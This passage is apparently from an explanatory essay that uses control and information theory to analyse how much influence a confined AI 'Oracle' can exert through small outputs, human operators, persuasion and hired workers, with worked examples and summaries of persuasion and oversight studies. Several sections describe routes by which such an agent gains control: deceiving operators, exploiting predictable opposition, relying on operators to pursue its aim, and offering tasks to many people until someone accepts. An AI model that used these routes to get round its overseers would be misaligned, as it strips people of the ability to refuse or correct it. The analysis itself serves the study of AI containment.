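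The gate example is equivalent to Touchette and Lloyd's example of a single bit that the controller can either keep or flip. The gate starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. Neither action removes any of it, because each sends the two possible starting positions to two different final positions. An accurate report of the gate's position supplies 1 bit, which lets the controller leave the gate shut every time. The theorem then holds with equality, since the 1 bit of uncertainty removed equals the 0 bits removable without the report plus the 1 bit the report supplies.

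Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, give a short proof that the total reduction in uncertainty about the state is at most ΔH(open) + I(X; C). Observing the state reduces the controller's uncertainty about it by I(X; C) on average. The controller is then like a blind one that started out better informed, so its action can remove at most ΔH(open) more. Someone who doesn't know what the controller observed can't be more certain of the result than someone who does, so the limit holds for them too.

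One bit of feedback can remove over one bit more uncertainty than acting blindly from the same starting situation. The gain is limited to one bit only if ΔH(open) is the most that blind action could remove from any starting situation. Suppose a sheep is equally likely to be in any of four fields, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. A farmer can send a dog through either the two northern fields or the two southern ones, and the dog drives any sheep it finds into a pen. A farmer who knows nothing pens the sheep half the time, which leaves 1.5 bits of uncertainty. A farmer who knows only whether the sheep is in the north or the south pens it every time, so that one bit removes an extra 1.5 bits. The theorem still holds, because the northern command could remove 1.58 bits by itself if the sheep were equally likely to be in each of three places, the two northern fields and the pen.

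The theorem also sets only a maximum. If the gate is open half the time and one report in ten is wrong, the reports carry 0.53 bits, and a program that acts on them removes exactly 0.53 bits. But if the gate is shut on 90% of evenings and one report in five is wrong, a program that acts on every report leaves the gate open 20% of the time, which is worse than doing nothing. The reports still carry about 0.1 bits, but even after a report of "open", the gate is more likely to be shut than open.

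Removing entropy is necessary but not sufficient for this kind of control, because a gate that is always open and a gate that is always shut both have zero entropy, whichever state the agent wants.

### When an agent can do without feedback

If the program can print "shut" or "open" on the slip instead of "change" or "leave", it no longer needs the reports, even though the printer still carries only 1 bit. "Shut" leads to a shut gate from either starting position, and "open" works the same way for the opposite goal. A program that prints "shut" every evening keeps the gate shut overnight without receiving any reports, as long as the operator obeys and nobody uses the bridge at night.

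Open-loop control is enough when an available action leads from all the likely starting states to the result the agent wants. Touchette and Lloyd describe such actions as many-to-one. Bolting a door, fully resetting a system and giving a clear instruction to a competent person can all work this way.

An operator told to "change" the gate can do so without knowing which position it is in, but one told to "shut" it must check, or push until the gate stops. With "shut", the operator needs the feedback instead of the program, as the caretaker did with the letter about the frozen pipes. How much feedback a confined agent needs therefore depends on what it asks people to do.

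### A blind controller in a chaotic system

Some systems offer no many-to-one actions. Touchette and Lloyd use the logistic map, a simple equation that can produce chaos:

next x = r × x × (1 − x).

With r = 3.7825, x stays constant if it starts exactly at a certain value, about 0.7356. If it starts 0.001 above that value, it is 0.0018 below it after one step and about 0.09 away after eight.

The controller in Touchette and Lloyd's simulation makes small changes to r whenever x is near the target. If x is too high by some amount, it raises r by seven times that amount. So when x is 0.001 too high, r goes up by 0.007, and x is only 0.0004 too low at the next step. But if x is 0.001 too low, the same increase in r makes the next deviation 0.0031, instead of 0.0018 without intervention. A controller that doesn't measure x can't reliably change r in the right direction, and in their words it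 "merely acts as a perturbation".

For these actions ΔH(open) is negative, because the uncertainty grows even with the best blind choice. To stop that growth, the controller must gain at least as many bits per step as the system's own motion adds. Touchette and Lloyd switched their controller on at step 50, and it held x close to the target until they switched it off at step 150, when the chaos returned at once.

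### The data-rate theorem

How much feedback an unstable system needs depends on how fast errors grow. Suppose a quantity should stay at a mark, and any deviation from it doubles each day. The controller knows only that the quantity is within a band 8 cm wide. A day later, the band is 16 cm wide. With one bit of feedback, the controller can learn which half the quantity is in and shift the quantity so that an 8 cm band is again centered on the mark. If deviations instead grow eightfold each day, the band becomes 64 cm wide, and narrowing it to 8 cm takes 3 bits.

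In general, a deviation that grows by a factor λ at each step requires at least

log₂ λ bits per step.

This is the data-rate theorem, which Kawan and Yüksel (2019) explain by counting in *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints*. A controller that has received n bits can distinguish at most 2ⁿ states, so it can use at most 2ⁿ different corrections, and deviations that grow faster require more corrections. The same count applies to the printer. If the operator only carries out the instruction on the slip, a program that can print only two different words can't contain deviations that more than double each day, no matter how detailed its questions are.

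Doubling is a borderline case. If fresh disturbances can also push the quantity up to 1 cm either way each day, the 8 cm band grows to 18 cm, and halving it leaves 9 cm. The next day halving leaves 10 cm, and the band keeps widening forever. *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) proves that with persistent random disturbances, the controller needs one more possible message than the whole-number part of λ, so three for exact doubling and nine for eightfold growth.

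A choice between two messages at each step is enough if the state less than doubles per step. Sahai and Mitter, in *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, give an example in which the state is multiplied by λ = 1.5 at each step and disturbed by up to 0.5 in either direction. The state starts within 2 units of the target, and the controller is told only which side it is on. If the state is on the high side, between 0 and 2, it will move to between −0.5 and 3.5. The controller subtracts 1.5, which brings the state back to between −2 and 2.

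That scheme would fail if disturbances were occasionally huge, because the bit would be the same "high" at 2 units as at 2,000. Kostina and colleagues solve this by sometimes using the bit to report whether the state is still within the expected range. If it isn't, the controller stops correcting and searches larger and larger ranges until it finds the state.

Knowledge can replace some of the feedback. In another example from Sahai and Mitter, deviations grow fourfold each step, which would normally require 2 bits of feedback per step, but the disturbance is always either +1 or −1. A controller that knows this can calculate everything else, so it needs only 1 bit per step to learn which disturbance occurred.

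Feedback can also be rare if errors don't compound. A clock that gains a second a day is a minute fast after two months, and someone can correct it at any time. For a class of systems that drift in roughly this way, *Minimal data rate stabilization of nonlinear systems over networks with large delays* (2007) shows that any average data rate above zero is enough to stabilize them, even with long delays. Some feedback is still necessary because without it nobody would notice the drift.

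### Why ordinary capacity may not be enough

The data-rate theorem assumes that every message arrives intact. If messages can be lost, a channel may have ample capacity and still be useless for control. The channel in Sahai and Mitter's counterexample has infinite capacity because each message is a number of unlimited precision, but it loses half the messages at random. Deviations again grow by a factor of 1.5 per step, and the controller cancels the whole deviation whenever a message arrives.

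Each further loss in a row is half as likely, but it multiplies the deviation by 1.5 and the squared deviation by 2.25. Since 2.25 × ½ is more than 1, long runs of losses dominate the average squared deviation, which grows without limit. The average deviation stays bounded because 1.5 × ½ is less than 1. So whether the channel is good enough depends on how much very large deviations matter.

Ordinary capacity assumes that the receiver can wait for a long block of messages before decoding it, and tolerates a small chance of error that never goes away. A controller has to act at once. If it misreads an old message, the resulting mistake keeps growing until the controller discovers it. Sahai and Mitter therefore define anytime capacity, the highest rate at which a receiver can keep revising its reading of all past messages so that

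probability of any error in messages at least d steps old ≤ K × 2^(−αd)

for some constant K. The number α measures how quickly old errors disappear. To keep the average squared deviation bounded, the channel must carry at least log₂ λ bits per step with α equal to 2 log₂ λ. For λ = 1.5, that is 0.58 bits per step, with the chance of an old error falling by a factor of at least 2.25 for each extra step.

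Watching a system is easier than steering it. If another controller has already stabilised the system, an observer can follow it through the channel that loses half its messages, and the observer's average squared error stays bounded because a wrong guess doesn't affect what happens next. A confined agent might therefore receive enough information to follow outside events but not enough to steer them.

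### The price of precision

The data-rate theorem gives a threshold for keeping errors bounded, but not the amount of information that finer control requires. *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general limit. When a controller holds a system in a steady state, information must flow from the system to the controller at least as fast as the system's entropy would start to rise if the controller switched off. The entropy doesn't change in a steady state, so the controller must remove uncertainty as fast as the system creates it.

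Suppose passers-by move the gate once a day on average, at random times, and a controller can now act at any moment. If s is the share of the time that the gate should be shut, the controller needs at least

(2s − 1) × log₂(s / (1 − s)) bits per day.

| Share of time the gate is shut | Minimum information per day |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits |
| 70% | 0.5 bits |
| 90% | 2.5 bits |
| 99% | 6.5 bits |
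| 99.9% | 9.9 bits |

The data-rate theorem requires no information here, because a gate has no deviation that keeps growing. The new limit shows that rough control needs little information but nearly perfect control needs a lot. The controller that meets a 70% target with the least information sometimes opens a gate that was correctly shut, because never doing so would take more accurate knowledge of the gate's position than the target requires.

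Leighton and colleagues assume that the uncontrolled system's next change depends only on its present state, and they don't cover goals such as reaching a new state by a deadline. They also note that a controller may need no information to spread a system's states more widely than they would spread by themselves. An agent that wants only to make an outcome less predictable can therefore do so without observing the system.

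### Two directions of information flow

Feedback carries information into an agent, and influence carries it out. Abel and colleagues pair empowerment with plasticity, the flow of information from what an agent observes to what it does. One party's plasticity is the other's empowerment, so when Alice and Bob play poker, how much Alice's bets can shape Bob's play is both her empowerment and his plasticity. An output-only system has no plasticity, so its operators cannot influence it while it runs.

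The two flows obey a conservation law. If A stands for all the agent's actions over some period and O for all its observations, then

I(A; O) = information flowing from A to O + information flowing from O to A.

The number of possible actions and observations limits the total of the two flows, so an agent can't maximise both over the same period. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the room at one end, the lever does nothing and the light goes on and off at random, so the mouse learns as much as possible. In the room at the other end, the lever completely determines the light, so the mouse learns nothing new.

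The measured flows can be misleading if they are taken to show that feedback comes at the expense of control. In the earlier gate example, with one report each evening, suppose passers-by now move the gate on one day in ten. We can then compare a program that tosses a coin to choose between "change" and "leave" with one that acts on accurate reports.

| Program | Flow from reports to slips | Flow from slips to reports | Gate shut after the operator's visit |
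|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 0 bits a day | 0.53 bits a day | 50% |
| Corrects the gate | 0.47 bits a day | 0 bits a day | 100% |

If somebody forged a single slip, the gate would probably be in the wrong position the next evening. Yet the correcting program seems to have no effect on the reports, because each slip is fully predictable from the previous report and so adds no information.

### Delay and the next question

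Feedback also loses value as it ages. If deviations double daily and reports arrive three days late, a disturbance of 1 cm grows to 8 cm before the controller can respond. A constant delay does not change Kostina and colleagues' minimum number of messages, so it makes errors larger without requiring more bits.

Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, show that some of this cost is unavoidable. If deviations grow at a rate p and the delay is τ, then errors in what the controller sees can produce movements at least

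e^(pτ)

times as large in the worst case. A person who balances a stick while looking at its top takes about 0.3 seconds to react. For a stick 1.5 metres long, the factor is at least 2.6. For one of 15 cm, which falls much faster, it is nearly 20. The limit depends on the stick and the delay, so a cleverer brain with the same delay couldn't beat it. Short delays do little harm: according to *To react or not to react?* (2014), a delay that is small compared with the time scale of the stick's fall only changes the size of its swings.

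The original program in the locked room can use what it learns from later questions only if the outcome can still change. When it learns from Tuesday's question about a second coat of paint that the town has built the bridge, it can no longer change Monday's answer. If it should have said "no", it can at most influence what the town does with the bridge next.

The program can still improve its next decision. Suppose one of its two words leads to a bridge 90% of the time and the other only 20%, but the program doesn't know which is which. It prints one, and a later question happens to reveal whether the town built a bridge. If the program assumes that a bridge means it printed the encouraging word, and that no bridge means it printed the other, it will be right 85% of the time. Changing its goal from preventing the next bridge to getting one then raises the chance of that bridge by 49 percentage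 points, out of the 70 that the channel allows. Without the feedback, changing the goal would have no effect.

To benefit from feedback, the program must store what it printed, or the question must include it. The next town must also respond like the last one. The program must also account for why the operator mentions some results and not others. If the operator mentions only bridges that the town has built, a program that ignores this selection will overestimate how often its answers lead to bridges.

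Silence can be informative if the program knows what would have triggered a message. Engineers use this in event-triggered control. In *Event-Triggered Stabilization of Linear Systems Under Bounded Bit Rates* (2014), the sensor transmits only when the system is about to violate its performance target. An operator who returns only when something has gone wrong provides similar feedback, because each day the operator stays away suggests that things are going well.

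### Applying these results to people

Touchette and Lloyd point out that their theorem doesn't rest on any physical principles. It concerns probabilities, so it applies to a town council as well as to a gate, if somebody can specify the council's possible states, the available actions and the probabilities that connect them. The same is true of the conservation law for information flow. In practice, nobody has a complete list of a council's states, so we can rarely put numbers into either formula.

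The other results apply to social systems mostly by analogy. We can't conclude that a rumour whose audience doubles every day takes exactly one bit of feedback a day to contain, because its growth slows as it runs out of new listeners, a denial may spread it further, and no single correction cancels it. Kawan and Yüksel note that even in engineering, treating a nonlinear system as linear works well near a fixed point but hardly at all for the system as a whole. The formula for delay also assumes a linear system, and Leighton and colleagues mention economics only as a possible future application.

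Fast-growing errors will probably still need more frequent feedback than slow-growing ones, and late reports will probably make unstable situations harder to manage. But people, unlike gates, notice problems and correct them without waiting for a slip, so an agent whose goal they share may need far less feedback than these limits suggest. If they don't share the goal, their corrections work against the agent, and it may need far more feedback.

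## Human operators as amplifiers of small outputs

Besides correcting an agent, people can amplify its outputs. When the program in the locked room answers "yes" to the question about the kettle, the operator presses a switch, which takes roughly a hundredth of a joule. Boiling the litre of water takes more than 300,000 joules, all from the mains. An amplifier is any arrangement in which a small signal governs a large supply that it doesn't provide. The Watt governor is another example, because its swinging balls move only a valve and the boiler supplies the steam.

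People can amplify a signal with money and authority as well as energy. An operator authorised to sign for a town can turn a "yes" into a £2 million contract, while a clerk without that authority can do almost nothing with the same answer. The gain (the size of the effect relative to the size of the signal) therefore depends on who reads the output. Designers can lower the gain without shortening the list of permitted answers, for example by requiring a second signature for anything that costs more than £500.

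### What an amplifier cannot add

A theorem called the data-processing inequality limits what any amplifier can do for the agent. If the slip affects the outcome only through what the operator does, then

I(slip; outcome) ≤ I(slip; operator's action).

The outcome can't carry more information about the slip than the operator's action does. Each further person in the chain can lose some of that information but can't restore what earlier people lost.

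Suppose the program prints "yes" and "no" equally often. The operator passes the answer to the town council as a recommendation, the council votes, and a contractor builds the bridge or doesn't. At each stage, people have a one-in-ten chance of going against the previous stage.

| Stage | Matches the slip | Information about the slip | What it sets in motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | 100% | 1 bit | A walk to the town hall |
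| Recommendation | 90% | 0.53 bits | A council meeting |
| Vote | 82% | 0.32 bits | £2 million |
| Bridge | 76% | 0.20 bits | 200 tonnes of steel |

The physical effects of the agent's message grow at every stage, but less of the information in it remains. Other people choose the bridge's colour and the height of its railings, just as they chose the merger's price and date. An operator can enlarge the effect of a message but can't increase the number of outcomes that the agent selects among.

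The inequality assumes that the slip and the outcome have no other connection, such as a budget that both the program and the council have read.

### Operators who pursue the aim themselves

An agent that can output only a few bits generally has little control. The main exception is when a human operator accepts the agent's aim, because the operator is also a controller. Unlike an electrical amplifier, which passes on a signal whatever its effects, the operator will keep working towards that aim.

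In the earlier example of the gate that passers-by move about once a day, keeping it shut 99% of the time required at least 6.5 bits of information a day, or about 2,400 bits a year. If the program has to order every correction, it needs all of this information. But if it prints "shut" once and the operator adopts that as a standing aim, the operator gets the information by looking at the gate, and the program sends only one bit all year.

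The operator also brings knowledge and skill. The program doesn't need information about which way the gate swings, and if a hinge breaks, the operator can mend it without instructions from the program. The only information the program needs is that the operator understands the word and will act on it.

None of this violates the data-processing inequality, because the program still selects between only two outcomes. To get a particular 200-character inscription on the gate, the program would have to send up to 950 bits, at the 4.75 bits per character used earlier, because even a skilled operator could not guess the text.

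Ashby's law of requisite variety specifies how many different responses a regulator needs. He compared it to the conservation of energy. A regulator's capacity can't be magnified directly, but it can be supplemented from elsewhere. His example was genes, which contain far too little information to specify everything an animal should do. Instead, they build a brain, which learns the rest from its surroundings.

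Ashby also thought that solving a problem is largely selecting the right answer from many possible ones. He argued that if machines could amplify selection, they could amplify intelligence. A person would state the conditions that a solution must meet, and an "intelligence amplifier" would search for something that met them. In the locked room, the roles can be reversed, so that the machine states the aim and the person searches for a way to achieve it.

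Someone who states an aim and leaves the method to someone else risks getting a solution they wouldn't have chosen. A caretaker asked to keep the pipes from freezing might turn off the water and drain them. This would protect the pipes, but the owner would come home to a house without water. To rule this out, the owner has to add conditions, each of which makes the instructions longer.

### Whose control is it?

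Operators won't help with every aim. Suppose the gate keeps cattle off the footbridge, and the slip reads either "open" or "shut". One operator follows either instruction. A second shuts the gate when told to, but ignores "open" and leaves the gate as passers-by left it, which is open half the time. A third always keeps the gate shut.

| Operator | Gate shut if the program's goal is "shut" | Gate shut if the program's goal is "open" | Difference |
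|---|---|---|---|
| Follows either instruction | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| Ignores "open" | 100% | 50% | 50 points |
| Always shuts the gate | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

If the program's goal is a shut gate, the gate ends up shut every time with each of the three operators. Someone who saw only these successes couldn't tell whether the program had complete control or none, but the changed-goal test distinguishes the three cases.

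The operator who ignores "open" shares control with the program. The program can choose between a gate that is reliably shut and one that is shut half the time, but the operator has ruled out one that is always open. The program may still have complete control over details the operator doesn't care about. If this operator would shut the gate at six or at eight, whichever time was on the slip, the program controls the time but not whether cattle can get onto the bridge.

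Refusal protects only against aims that the operator recognises. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that process by deceiving them. An operator who understands what an instruction will do and agrees to it shares control with the agent. If the agent deceives the operator, it denies them the chance to refuse an aim they might have rejected. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn against treating an available takeover button as proof that people have effective control.

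### A coin toss that changed the agent's preference

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports what amounts to a changed-goal test on experts. Fifty specialists in causal inference used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to analyse data on an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They had to make four decisions about the analysis, each with two defensible options, and then recommend whether to extend or end the programme. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) gives the example of choosing between crop yield per hectare and yield per dollar spent.

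For each analyst and each decision, a coin toss settled which option the agent would favour. The analysts didn't know this. The agent had to argue honestly for its option and, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, change its position if the evidence contradicted it.

On the four decisions about the analysis, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. If the coin had made no difference, the figure would have been 50%. Reversing the coin shifted the probability of a given choice by 72 percentage points, about the same as the effect of the slip on the footbridge. Some analysts had stated a preference before the agent argued for its own. Mediafax reports that 60% of them switched when the agent disagreed, and 6% when it agreed.

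The agent had less direct effect on the final recommendation. When the agent favoured extending the programme, 54% of analysts recommended an extension, compared with 36% when the agent favoured ending the programme. A difference this large could be chance in such a small trial. But the agent's randomly assigned preferences on the four earlier decisions were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. Much of the agent's effect on the recommendation may therefore have come through how the analysts did the analysis.

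Researchers would not have learned this from the analysts' own accounts. More than half of those who answered a questionnaire rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated points the agent had made, and only 15% mentioned the agent. To measure how much an agent affects its operators, researchers need to vary what the agent favours, as they would replace the word on the slip with a coin toss.

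In the trial, the agent had a lot of control over which option the analysts chose, but only among acceptable options that the researchers had selected. The trial doesn't show that the analysts would have accepted any option the agent favoured. The agent never favoured one that they had good reason to refuse, the farms were fictional, and people lose little by accepting the option they are offered when the alternative is equally defensible.

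### What reduces the gain

Operators may disregard the slip or misread it. Suppose an operator follows the slip with probability f and otherwise does whatever they would have done without it, and misreads the word with probability m. In the footbridge example, the program's goal then changes the chance of a bridge by

70 × f × (1 − 2m) percentage points.

If the operator follows four slips in five and misreads one in twenty, the program gets 50 points instead of 70. If the operator misreads half of the slips, the program gets no points.

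An operator who misread every slip as its opposite would be less of an obstacle than one who misread slips unpredictably. An agent that knew about the consistent misreading could print the opposite of what it meant and regain all the control it had lost. The same applies to an operator who distrusts the agent so much that they always do the reverse of its instructions. Opposition reduces the agent's control only if the agent can't predict it, or if the operator stops paying attention to the slip.

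Seeking other opinions reduces how often the slip decides the outcome. If the operator asks two other advisers and goes with the majority, the slip is decisive only when those two disagree. Two independent advisers who are each right 80% of the time disagree in 32% of cases. At 95% accuracy, they disagree in fewer than 10%.

But the advisers have to be different from the agent. If they are two more copies of the same program answering the same question, all three will agree and the program will decide every case. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* therefore suggests asking several slightly different Oracles and preventing them from communicating. A false answer would then succeed only if they all happened to give it, which is less likely if they have different motivations and don't know what the others want.

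The same paper suggests checking a random sample of answers, chosen only after the Oracle has given them, because an Oracle that could tell which answers people would check might answer those questions differently. This is a good way to catch frequent errors. If 1% of the answers are false, checking a thousand will almost certainly find at least one. But if the Oracle gives a single false answer in 100,000, checking a thousand has a 99% chance of missing it. When one answer could decide a merger, the operator needs to check that answer.

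Operators also have their own goals. An operator who badly wants the footbridge may act on a "yes" and find a reason to overrule a "no", in which case the town gets its bridge whatever the program prints. The program has the most influence over operators who haven't made up their minds.

Other operator habits also increase the effect of an agent's small outputs. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) review research on how people supervise automated systems. People tend to accept a system's suggestions even when the suggestions are wrong, and are more likely to agree with one if they see it before forming a view. People who must approve many requests in a row stop reading them closely. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that people who rely on automation for long enough lose the skills they would need to catch its mistakes. If so, an operator who redoes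 the engineering at first may eventually be unable to. To counter this, they recommend building pauses into the software, rotating the people who check the work, and practicing regularly without the AI.

### How often people follow one line of advice

Experiments on whether language models can change people's minds usually have the models write paragraphs of argument or hold conversations, so they are a poor guide to an Oracle that prints one word. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) includes a condition much closer to that case. In one experiment, 420 psychology students answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability. An AI assistant then advised them on five of these. Half the students received a single line stating that one of the options was correct, with no reasons. The others could discuss the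 question with the assistant for up to five minutes.

On the first four questions, the assistant was either always right or always wrong. The last question was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the assistant always backed the wrong answer to it. Only some students learned the correct answer after each question. The table shows how many switched to the wrong answer on the last question.

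| Form of advice | Did students learn the correct answers? | Assistant had been right | Assistant had been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| One line | No | 19% | 16% |
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |

Overall, the single line changed 17% of answers and conversation changed 42%. The line carried just 1 bit because it named one of two options. There was no group without advice, but the formula that Jones and colleagues use elsewhere for switching by chance gives only 2.5% for people this confident. One bit without an argument therefore made about one student in seven abandon a correct answer they were nearly certain of.

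Operators usually consult an Oracle about things they don't know, so they would probably follow it more often than this. In another of the experiments, students discussed questions they had been unsure about, and about 89% adopted the assistant's answer, whether or not the assistant had been right before. That experiment used conversation throughout, so it didn't measure how often unsure people follow a bare "yes". The participants were also students answering quiz questions, and a town council would presumably take more care over £2 million.

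The students who learned the correct answers became much less willing to follow a bad assistant, and those who didn't showed no sign of adjusting. So the operator, like the agent, needs feedback. In the locked room this feedback may come years late, when the bridge fails, or never, if a "no" stops the town from building a bridge that would have stood.

The students' trust in the assistant started high and fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes, although Jones and colleagues had expected people to start out wary and trust the assistant more as it proved reliable. An agent may therefore not need a long record of good answers before people act on what it prints.

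### Why free conversation is a different case

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison so far between AI systems and skilled human persuaders, who tried to persuade 6,923 people in 18,978 conversations. In the first study, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics, had been paid to do research and could win up to £1,000.

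These systems sent long replies, averaging 294 words, and a typical conversation had around six of them. At six characters per word and 4.75 bits per character, one reply could carry up to about 8,400 bits. An Oracle that gave one yes-or-no answer a day would need 23 years to send that many bits.

A second study limited the AI to messages of about 55 words, a fifth of their unrestricted length, sent at the speed of a human typist. Its advantage over the debaters, who by then had practised against it, fell from 4.1 points to zero. But the limited AI still moved opinions by about 10 points, compared with about 14 for the unlimited one, so the limits removed only about 30% of the effect. Each short message could still carry more than 1,500 bits.

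*Just the Facts* (2026), a study of how conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories, also suggests that moderate limits on length do little to weaken an AI's influence. Asking the AI to be as brief as possible roughly halved the length of its replies, but the AI almost certainly kept at least half of its usual effect. The limits would have to be far stricter to make a conversation resemble the slip from the locked room.

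Being able to say a lot to someone doesn't guarantee a large effect on them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment in which 3,160 people used a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. The eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinions by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved them by 21.

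The large difference suggests that people's attention to the subject matters a great deal. Outside experiments, many people never give it any. A political firm told CBS News (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*) that its more than 3 million texts had led to about 35,000 conversations, or roughly one for every 86 texts. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the persuasive power measured in studies has not carried over to the real world.

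A confined agent's influence over its operator depends on who raises the subject. If the operator asks whether to go ahead with a merger, the operator is already paying full attention to that decision when the agent answers. If the agent wants a merger but the operator only asks about footbridges, the agent is more like the chatbot that had to wait for the right subject to come up. An agent that can only answer "yes" or "no" can't raise a subject itself.

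The effects of conversation also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. This would make it hard for an agent to keep somebody working towards an aim for years after one conversation, but it matters less if the agent needs only one immediate decision. In the last study, people could give away any part of a £1 bonus straight after the conversation. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. Four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate, but the charity kept the earlier donations.

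### Agents that hire people

An AI agent that can hire people through an online service is at the opposite extreme from the program in the locked room. Zhu and Cai describe a scale of delegated authority that runs from making recommendations, through taking reversible actions that somebody must approve, to changing things directly. The program can only make recommendations. The agent has its own budget and decides what to ask for, so it does not depend on an operator to ask it the right question or to pay for the result.

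An agent that can choose who reads its messages does not depend on any one operator. In the locked room, a single operator's refusal is enough to stop the agent. If an agent can instead offer the same job to many people, and each accepts with a probability of only 5%, independently of the others, the chance that at least one accepts is 64% after 20 offers and over 99% after 100. The same refusal rate that would leave the confined agent with almost no control only delays this one.

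The people a confined agent hires can report back, so the agent can correct mistakes and pay for another attempt. They also supply physical labor, local knowledge and judgment, as the operator does with the gate. The data-processing inequality still applies, but it hardly restricts an agent that can write instructions of any length. People can refuse, however, and some jobs are so plainly wrong that nearly everyone would. Refusals of those jobs are not independent, so a hundred offers may be no more likely to succeed than one.

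## One worked example with all the parts

The examples so far have mostly varied one part of steering at a time. A calculation with eight possible outcomes shows how the channel, the program's knowledge, the operator's compliance and feedback combine.

Suppose a dial outside the locked room has eight positions, numbered 0 to 7, and turns past 7 back to 0. Each morning it starts at a position s, with all eight equally likely. The program prints a number a, and the operator turns the dial forward by a notches without looking at where it points. It ends at

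outcome = a + s (mod 8),

where "mod 8" means subtracting 8 if the total is 8 or more. If the dial starts at 6 and the operator turns it 3 notches, it ends at 1. The program wants it to end at 0, and exactly one turn achieves this from each starting position: 7 notches from 1, 6 notches from 2, and so on. The dial might adjust a lamp or a floodgate, but that kind of amplification doesn't change the odds.

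| What the program knows about s | Turns it can order | Chance that the dial ends at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 1/8 |
| Nothing | Any | 1/8 |
| Everything | None | 1/8 |
| Everything | Any | 1 |
| One bit | Any | 1/4 |
| Two bits | Any | 1/2 |
| Everything | 0 or 4 | 1/4 |
| Everything | 0, 2, 4 or 6 | 1/2 |
| Whether s is below 4 | 0 or 4 | 1/4 |
| Whether s is even | 0 or 4 | 1/8 |
| Everything | Any, but the operator complies 60% of the time | 0.65 |

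### An output without knowledge, and knowledge without an output

If the program has no printer and the operator leaves the dial alone, the dial ends at 0 only if it started there, which happens one morning in eight.

Being able to print any turn doesn't help a program that has no information about s. Printing 3, for example, works only if the dial starts at 5, and every other number also succeeds one time in eight. The slip still affects the dial every morning, because replacing the 3 with a 4 would always change where the dial ends.

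In *Quantifying causal influences* (2013), Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues discuss the same situation with two positions instead of eight. Changing one input changes the output for every fixed value of the other input, but leaves the output's statistics the same. They use this to reject the average causal effect, a common measure of causal strength, which would be zero here. *Decomposing causality into its synergistic, unique, and redundant components* (2024) calls this kind of causality synergistic, because the two inputs carry information about the output only together. For the dial, a and s together carry 3 bits about the outcome, and neither carries any alone.

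So someone who recorded only the slips and the final positions would find no correlation between them and might wrongly conclude that nobody acts on the slips. The channel from the slip to the dial also has zero capacity if s is unknown at both ends, but its capacity is 3 bits if the program knows s. Communication engineers study the same equation with s as noise, and *On Error Exponents of Encoder-Assisted Communication Systems* (2020) notes that a sender who knows the noise in advance can cancel it completely by subtracting it. The program does this by printing 8 − s, or 0 if the dial is already at 0. It then succeeds every morning and could reach any other target just as reliably.

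If a program has the value of s but no printer, it can predict exactly where the dial will end, but the dial's chance of ending at 0 is still 1/8.

Turning the dial by a given amount is like the instruction to "change" the gate. Under Touchette and Lloyd's entropy limit, only information about s can reduce uncertainty about the outcome. An instruction to "turn the dial to 0" would remove the need for that information, as "shut" did for the gate.

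### Partial knowledge

Suppose the program can order any turn but learns only whether s is below 4. Four starting positions remain possible, and the number it prints can be right for only one of them, so its chance of success is 1/4. If it learns two bits of s, two positions remain and the chance is 1/2.

Each number on the slip is right for one starting position. A program that receives one of m possible clues can match the clues with at most m different numbers, so it can succeed from at most m of the eight positions. With a free choice of turns, its best chance of success is therefore m/8. Aarhus University's course slides *Quantitative security* (2025) reproduce computer scientist Geoffrey Smith's proof of the same rule for guessing a secret.

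The rule depends only on the number of possible clues, not on how often each occurs. If the program learns only whether the dial is at 0, the clue carries 0.54 bits on average, because the answer is usually no. The program can print 0 when the answer is yes and 7 when it is no. It then succeeds if the dial starts at 0 or 1, so its chance of success is 1/4, the same as with a clue that carries a full bit.

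Mutual information is therefore a poor guide to a single attempt. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (Mestel, 2019) explains that it is an average suited to channels that are used many times. Smith illustrated the problem with two programs that each leak information about a secret number. If the number is 64 bits long, the first program publishes all of it when it is divisible by 8 and otherwise publishes a 1, which leaks about 8.2 bits on average. The second always publishes the last 9 bits. The second leaks more by this measure, but someone who sees its output has only one chance in 36 quadrillion of guessing the whole number, compared with about one in eight for the first.

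### Knowledge that the channel can use

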